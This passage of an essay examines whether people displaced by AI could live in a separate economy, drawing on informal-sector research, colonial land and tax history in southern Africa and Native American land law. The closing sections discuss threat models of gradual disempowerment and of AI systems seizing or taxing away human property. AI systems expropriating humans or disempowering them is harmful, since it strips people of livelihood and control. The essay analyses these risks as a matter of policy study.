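Informal workers have about as much schooling as formal workers, but only 7% of informal firms have a manager with a university degree, compared with 76% of formal firms. La Porta and Shleifer conclude that a shortage of educated managers may be the main thing holding informal firms back.

If educated managers make firms more productive, that would help a separate economy, because the people shut out by AI would include millions of accountants, engineers and shop managers. However, the surveys linking managers' education to firms' output don't directly measure how much machinery each firm has. Educated managers probably run the firms with better machines, so some of the output attributed to their education may come from the equipment. Unemployed managers would still have their education but not the factories they used to run, so they may produce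 less in a separate economy than the surveys suggest.

### What made firms register

A randomised experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, tested whether the cost of registration keeps firms informal. One group of firms received information about registering. A second also got free registration and a year of help from an accountant. Municipal inspectors visited firms in a third group and neighbours of firms in a fourth. Only direct inspection had an effect, raising a firm's chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points.

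In Sri Lanka, giving informal firms information and refunding their registration costs did not lead more of them to register. About a fifth registered when researchers offered them payments equal to between half a month and one month of a typical firm's profit, and about half registered when offered two months' profit. Firms that registered earned more over the following two and a half years, but mostly because a few of them grew a great deal.

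These results are strong evidence against de Soto's explanation. A Brazilian programme for businesses with at most one employee provides further evidence against it. *Informality*, a research review by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), reports that eliminating the cost of registering had no effect, but a later tax cut for these businesses raised formalisation by about 11%.

The experiments are less useful for separating tax evaders from firms too unproductive to register, because both would ignore cheaper registration. *Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) separates them with a model in which firms choose whether to register and whether to hire workers off the books. Applied to Brazil, the model implies that 9.3% of informal firms are productive firms kept from registering by the cost. Another 41.9% could survive as formal firms but profit from evasion, and the remaining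 48.8% could not survive as formal firms.

These estimates come from a model, not from observing firms under different rules. But both they and the World Bank surveys cast doubt on La Porta and Shleifer's view that informal firms pose little threat to formal ones. In the surveys, 12.9% of formal firms named competition from informal firms as their biggest obstacle, and only access to finance was named more often. Formal and informal firms that compete for the same customers are part of the same economy.

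There is also good evidence that formal jobs are scarce. When a trade agreement with the United States increased Vietnam's exports, formal firms expanded and workers moved to them from informal businesses. Ulyssea and colleagues report one estimate that the average informal employee would give up 18.7% of their earnings to have the same job on formal terms, mainly because a formal job would be more stable and improve their prospects of finding other work.

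### A refuge that took years to open

Brazil's tariff cuts in the 1990s offer a partial test of whether people could find informal work if AI eliminated their formal jobs. Between 1990 and 1995, the government cut the average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%. Clothing and rubber manufacturers lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farms and mines lost little. *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) uses national censuses from 1991, 2000 and 2010 to compare regions that depended on the hardest-hit industries with other regions in the same state.

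The table shows their results for a region whose tariff cut was 10 percentage points larger than another's.

| Difference from the less affected region | By 2000 | By 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working-age people without any work | 3.0 points higher | No clear difference |
| Working-age people in informal work | Somewhat higher | 5.3 points higher |
| Earnings of informal workers | About 4% lower | No clear difference |

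Informal work, mostly self-employment, eventually replaced the lost jobs. But five years after the tariff cuts ended, many people in the hardest-hit regions still had no work. A group without savings or public support might not last that long.

The study is persuasive about cause and effect because the tariff cuts closely followed a structure of protection dating from 1957, so officials probably didn't design them around each industry's prospects in the 1990s. But the censuses don't follow individuals, so the people who found informal work by 2010 may not all be the ones who lost formal jobs. The comparison also can't show the effect on Brazil as a whole.

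Ponczek and Ulyssea (2022), in *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade*, find that after the tariff cuts, regions with more enforcement of labour rules had less informal work to fall back on and lost more jobs overall. Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Trade and Domestic Distortions*, find that informal work limits unemployment in a downturn but can make the fall in real incomes worse, because it keeps labour in less productive uses.

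Dix-Carneiro and Kovak were surprised that informal earnings had recovered by 2010, since they expected so many new workers to push them down. Earnings may have recovered because the affected regions had lost only some of their formal jobs, so informal traders still had customers with wages.

### Who buys and who supplies

La Porta and Shleifer describe informal firms as operating in "an economic space of their own". As evidence, they note that only 2% of informal firms sell to large firms, compared with 14% of formal ones. They also argue that the informal sector survives because it sells cheap, low-quality goods to customers who are mostly informal workers. A modern factory has to sell a lot to cover its fixed costs, which is hard where most people can't afford its products.

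The figure of 2% leaves out informal sellers' dependence on formal wages. A woman who sells lunches outside a factory sells nothing to the factory, but she depends on its payroll. Surveys of household spending show that richer households spend a smaller share of their budget in informal shops, according to a later chapter of the review on VoxDev. This fits La Porta and Shleifer's account, but a smaller share can still be more money. For example, a household that earns 200 a month and spends 80% of it in informal shops brings them 160, while one that earns 1,000 and spends 40% brings them 400.

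Informal economies also get goods from formal firms. Hart points out that cigarettes from multinational companies reach smokers in poor cities through street traders. The traders earn a living by selling the cigarettes, but nobody in the slum makes them. The same is true of phones, cement, medicines and most cloth.

Tax rules make it harder for informal businesses to sell to formal ones. Under a value-added tax, a registered firm can deduct the tax its suppliers have paid, but only if they are registered too. A registered restaurant therefore has a reason to avoid an unregistered baker, though the baker can still buy flour from a registered mill. Since a group's spending outside is limited by its income from outside, informal workers have to pay for the flour mainly with money from formal workers' households, relatives abroad or the government.

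The sums from abroad and from governments are large. Migrants send home well over $600 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries. Brazil's cash transfer programme, Bolsa Família, reaches many informal workers. A study described by Ulyssea and colleagues finds that two years after the programme expanded in 2009, the places where payments rose most had up to 2% more formal jobs. Some of these jobs went to people who had never been in the programme, so the money evidently spread beyond the recipients.

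Informal workers also use public roads, schools, clinics and power lines, even when they pay little tax towards them.

Informal firms have less secure access to land. In the World Bank surveys, 11.2% of them name it as their biggest obstacle, compared with 5% of formal firms. Many occupy their premises illegally and fear eviction. In Nairobi, developers have replaced some slums with formal high-rise housing as the land became more valuable. Informal economies may therefore last longest on land that richer buyers don't yet want.

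### If formal wages fell away

A simple model shows what losing formal customers would do. Let F be the total pay of formal workers, s the share of it that they spend on informal goods, and m the share of informal income that informal workers spend on one another's goods. Total informal income, Y, is then

Y = sF + mY, which gives Y = sF / (1 − m)

Suppose 100 formal workers earn 10 each, for a total of 1,000, and spend 30% of it on informal goods. If 100 informal workers spend 60% of their own income on one another's goods, the 300 from formal workers makes up the other 40% of informal income. Total informal income is therefore 300/0.4 = 750, or 7.5 per informal worker.

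Now suppose half the formal workers lose their jobs and start selling things on the street. Existing informal workers lose half their outside customers and gain 50 competitors. F falls to 500 and Y to 375, which 150 people have to share. Each gets 2.5, a third of what informal workers earned before.

If formal pay falls to zero, so does Y, partly because informal workers would lack money to trade with. In the original example, they bought 450 worth of goods from each other, and they would still have the skills to make those goods. They could record the sales in a mutual credit ledger instead of paying cash. The 50 or 100 newcomers could also work for them, and everybody would have the time they used to spend serving formal customers.

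But part of the 450 relied on things that the other 300 paid for. A barber could carry on for years with the same scissors, but a tailor would run out of cloth and thread, and a minibus driver would run out of fuel within days. How much of the trade would survive depends on how much of it needs regular supplies like these and on whether members could make substitutes.

Small farmers with secure land would probably do best. Much informal work is farming, some of it to feed the farmers' own families. Like the Russian households that grew potatoes in the 1990s, these families could still eat if their customers disappeared, though they would lose fertiliser and medicine. People in city slums would have to find someone willing to trade food for their services, which members of Argentina's barter clubs found difficult.

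Informal economies are strong evidence that people will keep trading with each other for generations without contracts, bank loans or legal protection, even alongside far more productive firms. They give little reason to think people could do without those firms' wages and goods. Peru's experience suggests that growth in the formal economy doesn't necessarily make informal workers richer.

An AI-dominated economy could also remove one protection that informal firms have now. If automated factories could profitably make small batches of cheap goods, they could sell to poor customers whom today's formal firms ignore.

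### If the export path closes

Countries that have escaped informality have mostly done so by exporting. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in The Argument, points out that almost every country that became rich after Britain started with clothing and textiles, which require a lot of labour and fairly simple machines. Badly paid factory jobs attract people whose alternative is subsistence farming or informal services. The factories can pay these workers because customers in rich countries want cheap goods. Those customers don't care who makes their socks, so they will have no reason to buy from people if robots can make socks more cheaply.

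Vietnam's experience supports the first half of the argument, because exports did draw workers out of informal businesses. The second half is a forecast, and the essay doesn't estimate when robots will become cheaper than low-paid garment workers. The worldwide share of informal work stopped falling after 2019, too early for AI to be the cause. But according to Dawn, the ILO now lists AI adoption, uncertain trade policy, low foreign investment and stagnant trade among the obstacles to improving working conditions by expanding trade-related jobs.

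If the path closed, poor countries would come closer to the exclusion scenario than rich ones, because they have less money for public support and their people own few shares in AI companies. These countries would earn less from exports, and migrants who lost their jobs abroad would send less money home. Some countries could still sell minerals, but if robots did the mining, the income would go to whoever controlled the permits. According to the essay, this could encourage coups and repeated violence.

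People in these countries would also have some advantages over newly unemployed people in a rich country. Many already grow food, repair old machines and live with little help from the state. The Argument's essay suggests that cheap AI tools could help local industries serve local customers by replacing imported expertise and lowering the cost of education and health care. If La Porta and Shleifer are right about managers, good advice by phone might raise the output of informal firms considerably.

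One reader of the essay, more optimistic than its author, expects communities to pool their money for a few robots, use the earnings to buy more, and grow exponentially. This could work if the robots earned enough from local customers to cover their cost. But the community would have to import the first robots, and it would need foreign currency to pay for them just as its exports and remittances were shrinking.

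## Taxes, laws and the taking of land

Informal businesses last partly because governments rarely tax them or make them follow the rules. In the scenario so far, the state also leaves people alone, apart from protecting their property. A state that got most of its revenue from AI firms might instead demand taxes in money that people shut out of the AI-dominated economy no longer earn, make it illegal or expensive for them to provide for themselves, or take their land.

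Colonial governments in southern Africa did all of these things to farmers who had been feeding themselves and selling a surplus. Within two generations most of those farmers' families depended on wages, though historians disagree about how much of the change compulsion caused.

### A tax on land that has become valuable

A group with no outside income can stop buying from outsiders but still has to pay tax. If the state accepts only national money, members have to get it by selling food, labour or property to outsiders every year.

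An ordinary property tax could have this effect without anyone intending it. Take the owner from the earlier example, who grows 12 units of food a year on one hectare and needs 8 of them to live on. Suppose investors want a 5% return and the government charges 2% of the land's price each year. Buyers will then pay a price, V, at which the rent covers both:

rent = 0.05V + 0.02V, so V = rent / 0.07

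| | Rent of 2 | Rent of 15 | Rent of 15, expected to grow 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the land | 29 | 214 | 375 |
| Yearly tax | 0.6 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Left from a harvest of 12 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

Once AI firms bid the rent up to 15, the tax leaves the owner with slightly less than they need, even though the field produces as much as before. If investors expect rents to keep rising, they pay more for land today (the 0.07 becomes 0.04), and the tax takes most of the harvest.

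The owner could lease the field to an AI firm for 15, pay the 4.3 in tax and buy food with the rest, which would give them a better living than farming did. But their landless neighbours, who used to mend the owner's roof in exchange for potatoes, would lose their supplier. The tax would therefore break up the separate economy even if it made every landowner richer.

Farmers already have some protection from this, because all US states tax farmland favourably, often by valuing it according to what it can earn as a farm. That would help if the rival bidder were a data centre, but it would do little against automated farms, which would raise the value of the field as farmland too. The government could also share out the revenue equally, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal, and the owner of an average plot would then get back as much as they paid.

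### Farmers who could pay in grain

In the nineteenth century, many African farmers could pay colonial taxes by selling crops and animals instead of working for others. Bundy's *The Response of African Peasants in the Cape to Economic Changes, 1870-1910* describes Fingoland, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, where about 6,000 families owned 182,000 sheep and 37,000 cattle. In 1870 they sold £60,000 worth of wool, or about £10 per family. A compiler of statistics judged the African district of Peddie more productive than the European district of Albany. One farmer recalled secretly banking part of the wages he was supposed to send his father until he had £80. He spent it on oxen and a plough, and later accumulated £1,000 and bought a farm.

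Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, began in a similar way. The British South Africa Company, a private firm, governed it until 1923 and introduced a hut tax in 1894. Arrighi's *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective* (1970) reports that Africans sold about £350,000 worth of grain, livestock and other produce in 1903 and had been supplying most of the food for the mines. The tax forced people to sell either produce or their labour, and most sold grain. By a 1903 estimate, earning cash through wages took about three times as much effort as earning it by selling produce.

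People who had lost their land and cattle had less choice about working for wages. MacKenzie's *Chartered Africans* cites returns from 1904 showing that 46% of able-bodied men in Matabeleland had worked for wages for at least three months, compared with 21% in Mashonaland. The Ndebele of Matabeleland had lost far more land and cattle than the Shona, but they also had a longer tradition of working for Europeans.

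### Closing off the alternatives

The Company had expected to find as much gold as there was around Johannesburg. But in 1910 the ten leading Rhodesian mines made a profit of £614,000, compared with nearly £7 million for the eleven leading Johannesburg mines. Arrighi argues in *The Political Economy of Rhodesia* that the Company promoted white farming to raise the value of its railways, mining claims and land. The new farmers wanted African workers and also had to compete with African farmers.

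Employers openly told an official commission in 1910 how they hoped to get workers, according to Mosley's *The Settler Economies*. The Mashonaland Farmers' Association wanted the government to double the tax, confine Africans to reserves and make every able-bodied man work three months a year. An association of small miners suggested raising or lowering the poll tax according to the labour supply. The government didn't go that far. After 1903 it stopped changing tax rates to control the labour supply, but officials often collected the tax more energetically in years when employers were short of workers.

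Pressure on land had a greater effect. In 1908 the Company began charging rent to Africans who lived on land it had not yet sold. An ordinance that year taxed landowners for tenants who paid rent, but not for tenants who worked instead. Many families moved to the reserves, which were further from railways and buyers. In 1916 a commission cut the reserves by more than a million acres. Green (2016) reports in *The development of settler agriculture in British Africa revisited* that after 1930, tenants on white-owned farms could legally pay only in labour.

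The state meanwhile helped the settlers sell their crops. It cut the railway charge for exporting maize by 40% in 1910 and by another 21% in 1922, and raised charges on imported consumer goods to help pay for the second cut. From the 1930s, official marketing schemes paid Africans less than Europeans for maize, and a levy on cattle took part of what Africans earned from their herds. Machingaidze's *Company rule and agricultural development* describes a large body of law and practice that kept African producers from becoming competitors.

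Mosley points out that the lower crop prices pushed people into wage work more effectively than a poll tax. Suppose a month of farming brings in 10 and a month of wage work 9. A poll tax of 2 leaves 8 for the farmer and 7 for the worker, so farming still pays better. A charge of 2 on crops alone reduces the farmer's income to 8 but leaves the worker's at 9, so the farmer takes the job.

The Cape had similar rules. It charged no duty on European farm implements but 25% on hoes for African use, and it put an excise duty on tobacco grown by Africans. The Glen Grey Act of 1894 limited plots in one district to about 3.4 hectares and each man to a single plot, so that nobody could build up a larger farm. It also taxed men who had not spent three months of the year working outside the district. One witness told a later commission that plots should be too small to live on but large enough for a man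 to leave his wife and children there while he went out to work.

Bundy gives figures for African farmers around the town of Alice:

| | 1875 | 1925 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crops and livestock products sold | £19,273 | £10,376 |
| Spent in the town's shops | £21,073 | £20,048 |
| Share of that spending that went on food | 20% | 64% |

By 1925 they were buying much of what they used to grow, presumably with wages. Bundy considers the loss of land the main cause, but he also lists drought, cattle disease, price slumps and traders who faced no competition. Railways also hurt them by bringing in American wheat, which undercut African wheat on the diamond fields. That would have happened under a friendly government too.

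Rules can also make self-provision expensive unintentionally. If a food licence costs $500 a year, it adds 5 cents to each basket for a firm that sells 10,000 baskets and $5 for a household that sells 100. In an AI-dominated economy, rules would probably be written for large automated producers, and small producers would have to ask for exemptions, as the Amish have done. A separate economy's own currency would be another obvious target for a ban, since a central bank shut down Wörgl's notes while they were still popular.

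### The Natives Land Act of 1913

South Africa's Natives Land Act barred Africans from buying or renting land outside listed reserves. *The Historical Context and Legacy of the Natives Land Act of 1913* (Beinart and Delius, 2014) argues that the Act took no land directly, although people often say it did, and that it had a limited effect at first because most of the dispossession had happened in the nineteenth century. *1913 land act*, by Beinart and Delius in the Mail & Guardian (2013), says that the reserves initially covered about 7% of the country, not the 13% usually cited, and that Africans in most areas already depended partly on migrants' wages.

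The Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Natives' Land Act* gives figures that a government commission collected between 1913 and 1916. Nearly half of Africans lived on reserves, mission land and African-owned farms, which together made up 8.9% of the land. More than a third lived on white-owned land, many of them as tenants who paid in cash, crops or labour. The Natives' Land Act was meant to turn such people into workers. Its effects were most severe in the Orange Free State, where it banned sharecropping immediately and hundreds of families had to leave with their animals and look for somewhere else to live.

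The Cape was exempt from the ban on buying land because African men there could qualify for the vote by owning property, and the ban would have interfered with that right. Bundy, in *Casting a long shadow*, notes that a 1936 law enlarged the reserves but took the vote away from these men.

The motives for the Act are still disputed. Fourie, in *What did Sol Plaatje Find on his Journey through South Africa?*, thinks the government gave in to a small group of mostly Free State politicians who were threatening to split the ruling party, and *The Natives Land Act, 1913* also explains it mainly as political appeasement. Fourie and two colleagues used the heights of black men to measure living standards, since badly nourished children grow up shorter. Heights fell among men born in the first three decades of the century. This supports the view that life was getting worse, but the Act was passed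 partway through the decline, so its effect can't be isolated from these data.

### How much does compulsion explain?

The economist William Barber explained Rhodesia's migrant workers with a version of Lewis's model. In his account, African farms could spare half their men at any time without losing output, so the men took jobs to add to the family's income. Officials may have had to use taxes to push them into wage work at first, but after that the wages were enough to attract them.

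Arrighi replies that the men did a good deal of farm work and that employers were short of labour in most years before 1920. Wages should therefore have risen, but they were lower in 1922 than in 1904. He thinks employers stopped bidding against each other and settled on a customary wage, enough for a man to feed himself and send a little to his family, who grew their own food. When too few men would work for that wage, employers turned to the government.

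Arrighi also claims that African farming became steadily less productive, but Mosley's statistics contradict this. Grain output per African was about the same in 1955 as in 1914. However, 1955 is a somewhat favourable year for the comparison, because output was 25% below its 1914 level in 1950 and 18% below it in 1960. All these figures rest on rough official estimates. Mosley also finds that real wages rose during the 1930s, when Arrighi thinks labour had become abundant. But they had fallen by more than half between 1914 and 1921, and in 1959 they were only 20% above their 1914 level. The figures make a collapse of African farming unlikely, but they show little improvement over forty-five years, which is a poor result in a growing economy.

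Other historians doubt that the authorities were in control. Green estimates that tenants' share of the workforce on white farms never fell below 35%, and he thinks farmers hired wage workers because they couldn't stop tenants from leaving. MacKenzie thinks the policies produced their results "as much unwittingly as wittingly". The 1908 measures drove people into the reserves, which for some years supplied few workers. The effects evidently varied from place to place, since Mosley quotes an official who reported in 1913 that most farmers in his district had all the workers they needed thanks to the ordinance.

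Barber's account is the least convincing, because it doesn't explain why wages fell during a labour shortage. The other accounts differ mostly on intentions and timing. A tax, a rent and a long distance to the nearest railway can together put a farmer out of business, whether or not anyone planned the combination.

### When only the land is wanted

The settlers' need for labour gave Africans some bargaining power. An official in Mazoe reported in 1913 that landowners near a reserve had to offer their tenants milder terms because the tenants could easily move to the reserve. An official in Bulawayo complained that clearing Africans from the land around the town was damaging its labour supply. Employers who need workers next month have a reason to keep them alive and nearby. The reserves were a cheap way to do this because they fed the workers' families.

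An AI-dominated economy would have no such reason, and no use for a poll tax meant to force people into wage work. People living on land that nobody else wanted might therefore have less to fear than Africans did in 1910. But where AI firms wanted the land, they would lose nothing by removing the people on it.

South African farmers reached roughly this position after the Second World War. They had 22,000 tractors in 1947 and 122,000 in 1961, according to Bundy's later essay. Once machines could do the tenants' work, landowners evicted hundreds of thousands of tenants, and the government moved many to the reserves. Rennie's *White farmers and labour tenants* similarly finds that labour tenancy in Rhodesia ended because it stopped being profitable, not for political reasons.

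The United States is a closer precedent, because white settlers there mostly wanted Native Americans' land rather than their labour. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. The government treated the remaining land as surplus and opened much of it to settlers.

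Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934. They lost roughly 60 million acres as surplus land or in related cessions. Individual owners lost about 27 million more after they received full title, often because they sold cheaply, borrowed against the land or could not pay the property tax. From 1906, officials could end the trust period early for owners they considered competent, and they sometimes issued full title, which made the land taxable, to people who had not asked for it.

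Some supporters of the Act sincerely believed that private title would protect Native Americans from further seizures. It protected them from one kind of loss but exposed them to several others, which suggests that giving every household its own plot would not be enough to secure a separate economy.

### Protections and their price

In 1934, Congress stopped dividing reservations and extended the trusts indefinitely. Owners can't sell trust land without federal approval, and states can't tax it. These restrictions have protected the land well. The federal government now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals, more than they had in 1934.

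But the restrictions have made the land hard to use. When owners die, their heirs usually inherit shares of a plot instead of separate pieces. In a 1987 case, the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. It earned $1,080 a year in rent and cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year to administer, and the owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Trust land is also hard to mortgage. In 1992 the economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck estimated that farm output per acre was 30 to 40% lower on individual trust land, and 80 to 90% lower on tribal trust land, than on land with full title. They tried to adjust for land quality, but settlers had taken much of the best land, so the restrictions may account for less of the gap than these figures suggest.

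Treaties have a mixed record. An 1867 treaty required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men before the Kiowa and their allies gave up any more land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break it. Tribes in Washington State did better with treaties from the 1850s that guaranteed their right to fish. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that these treaties entitled them to up to half the salmon catch in their traditional fishing areas, and the Supreme Court largely agreed in 1979. These rulings came more than a century after the treaties, when the country was rich enough to give up the fish easily.

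Promises of tax exemption have sometimes held too. In *Choate v. Trapp* (1912), the Supreme Court stopped Oklahoma from taxing plots that Congress had promised to leave untaxed.

Secure land does not guarantee a living, however. Basutoland, now Lesotho, lost much of its best farmland in wars with the Orange Free State, but under British protection it kept white settlers from owning the rest. It still went from exporting grain to sending a large share of its men to South African mines. The Basotho had to pay taxes, feed a growing population and compete with cheaper foreign grain.

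Community land trusts try to provide this protection without a treaty. A non-profit organisation owns the land permanently, leases it to the people who live on it, and usually limits the price at which they can sell their homes. In a survey by Emily Thaden, 0.46% of mortgages in American land trusts were in foreclosure at the end of 2010, compared with 4.63% of home mortgages nationally. The form of ownership explains only part of the difference, because most of the buyers had jobs, and the trusts choose buyers carefully and help those who fall behind.

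New Communities was the trust that most resembled a separate economy. Black civil rights activists founded it in Georgia in 1969 and farmed about 5,700 acres, which they had bought with borrowed money. When drought ruined their crops, federal officials delayed the emergency loans that white farmers were getting, and in 1985 the group lost everything to foreclosure. In 2009 it won $12 million in a settlement over racial discrimination in federal farm lending, and it used part of the money to buy a former plantation.

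## What a separate economy would mean for human control

South African landowners had no reason to keep their tenants once tractors could do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could put nearly everyone in a similar position, and that governments as well as employers would lose their reasons to look after people. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because competition would push firms and governments to keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option.

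### Why economies and states have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Most production is therefore done by people, for people. If AI systems did the work, workers would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

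Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in a 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A state that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a willing army has a reason to extend the vote. Police officers can also refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that taxed AI firms and used automated police could manage without any of this cooperation.

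The history fits this argument reasonably well, but there are exceptions. Rich countries, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and don't serve in the army. But pensioners vote, and they have working children who expect to grow old too. Under full automation, pensioners would still have their votes, but the state would have little need for their children's work or military service.

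### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people may live better than they do now, but their share of income and decisions keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI firms might outbid them for land and energy, or manufacturers might find AI firms better customers and stop making things that only people need.

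A separate economy could prevent absolute disempowerment if its members grew their own food and made their own necessities. But it might make their relative disempowerment complete. If people kept producing what they produce today while the AI-dominated economy grew to 99 times that size, they would live as they do now, but on 1% of the world's income. They would have very little influence over the other 99% because they would not work in it, manage it or buy from it.

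Some people might not mind having little influence over the wider economy. The Amish have never had much influence over the US economy, and most of their children choose to stay Amish. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if nobody gets poorer, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chose. People with 1% of the income may also be unable to defend the land that feeds them, in which case relative disempowerment would eventually lead to the more extreme outcome.

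Kulveit and colleagues cite the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media have strengthened ties between tribes. Yet these cultures have little influence within modern states.

The comparison with Native American reservations works for culture but gives little support for economic separation. Most Native Americans live away from reservations, and tribal casinos take in more than $40 billion a year, largely from outsiders. Tribes have regained some influence through outside money and outside courts, as in the salmon cases, rather than by withdrawing. Their present position also came after generations of poverty and land loss, so their history is not a reassuring guide to the transition.

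### What a fallback would give people

If a government offers each household a transfer worth 20 units of food a year, on condition that nobody in the household joins a protest, a household with no land has to accept. One that needs 8 units and can grow 12 can refuse, and the government can't starve it into changing its mind. A household's fallback only has to be enough to live on, even if it's worth less than the offer.

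This kind of bargaining power is useful only if somebody still wants something from the household, such as its vote, its land or its silence. Somebody probably will for some time, even if nobody wants its labour.

A household that feeds itself would also have less at stake in the politics of transfers. Duvenaud expects those politics to be nasty. If the total budget for a universal basic income is fixed, he told Wiblin, people become like baby birds cheeping for food, and whatever one gets is lost to the others. The government has to decide who deserves what, so each group has a reason to argue that another group's way of life is less deserving. (He concedes that people might instead persuade the government to enlarge the total.)

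A separate economy would also help maintain human skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human abilities as soon as they foresee automation, which makes people less useful and speeds up the automation. A separate economy would still need nurses, mechanics and surveyors, so it would have to train them. That training would also help preserve the practical knowledge assumed in the floor argument. But knowing how to mend a pump doesn't help anyone check what an automated bank is doing, so some people would need to stay involved with the AI-dominated economy to do that.

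### What people would give up by leaving

People who withdraw from the AI-dominated economy can no longer threaten to strike or boycott, and they give up more leverage if they leave early. In 2026, American households still buy most of what the economy produces and do most of the work, so a mass withdrawal would give up a great deal of leverage. It would give up very little once AI firms neither employ people nor sell them much.

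People shut out of the AI-dominated economy would still have their votes, and they could well be a majority. But Kulveit and colleagues think elections may matter less as politicians rely on AI systems to write, interpret and carry out laws. A government could also offer people secure land in exchange for giving up political rights, roughly the trade that South Africa imposed on African voters in the Cape in 1936.

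Some governments can already fund themselves without their citizens' taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future state that lives off AI revenue with today's oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014 and kept the same autocrat for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

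The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers in such states spend on welfare according to how threatened they feel. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion. Two countries can't prove the theory, but if it is right, a government has little reason to be generous to a population that quietly feeds itself. It also has less reason to be harsh, because people who are busy working would be less of a threat. Duvenaud fears that if 30 or 40% of people had nothing to do but protest, governments would restrict civil liberties to survive.

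A whole country that tried to separate would at least have its own courts and army. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. Like a separate village, the country would then have stronger neighbours that might not leave it alone.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

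In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that current law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They argue that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, both sides would gain more from repeated trade than from conflict. But this argument relies on AI systems wanting to buy human labour, and in the exclusion scenario they would not want to.

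In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) tries to do without that assumption. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and Alaska could not win a war. His main answer is that other owners would fear being next and stop investing. When the Bolsheviks seized nearly all industry after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%. Assadi thinks AI systems that owned property would reason the same way and leave human owners alone, even if people did nothing but collect rent.

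In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, Daniel Filan objects that AI systems could agree on an obvious dividing line and take property only from those who produce nothing useful. Assadi replies that today's best AI systems will become obsolete too, so a rule that the useless lose their property would threaten every AI system that expected newer ones to replace it.

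Governments have taken one kind of property without frightening the owners of other kinds, which counts against this clever reply. After the Second World War, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea made landlords sell most of their rented farmland at low prices. Other people kept building factories, and all three economies grew very quickly. These reforms took property mostly from people who collected rent, unlike the Bolsheviks, who took it from the people who ran production. Human owners in Assadi's scenario would resemble the landlords more than the factory owners.

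Filan also worries about accidents. He imagines that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of trying to take some human property, even though doing so would be unwise. If 200 such systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but hopes that AI systems would police one another.

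Assadi's views on partial expropriation may matter more for a separate economy. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. He wanted to obtain the rest through what Assadi calls semi-coerced sales. Assadi considers this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. He thinks Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. A farming community forced to sell nine-tenths of its land would go hungry unless the buyers also supplied much better ways to farm.

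Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely when a powerful and sharply distinct society of AI systems suddenly meets human society, and least likely when people and AI systems have long shared organisations and laws. A separate economy would make people and AI systems more distinct. Its members could reduce the risk of expropriation by registering their land the same way AI owners do, so that cancelling one title would cast doubt on the others.

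Duvenaud is more pessimistic. He imagines that he has accepted leaving the economy and lives with his family in a commune on an acre of land. Eventually the government or others in the economy come to see the commune as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. He expects this only after a long and perhaps pleasant period, once growth has made some basic resource scarce again.

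He also points to the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the new wealth. But aristocrats kept much of their land for generations, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of expropriation. Taxes later harmed their estates more than outright seizure did. The top rate of estate duty rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949, and the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets in 1911.

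Some critics of Assadi's position expect something similar from AI systems, which could legally support taxes on land or materials so high that people could not afford to live. The reply is that other AI systems could then use the same tactic against whoever proposed such a tax. That threat might protect people from a tax on all property, but not from a land tax, which AI systems could afford more easily than farmers.

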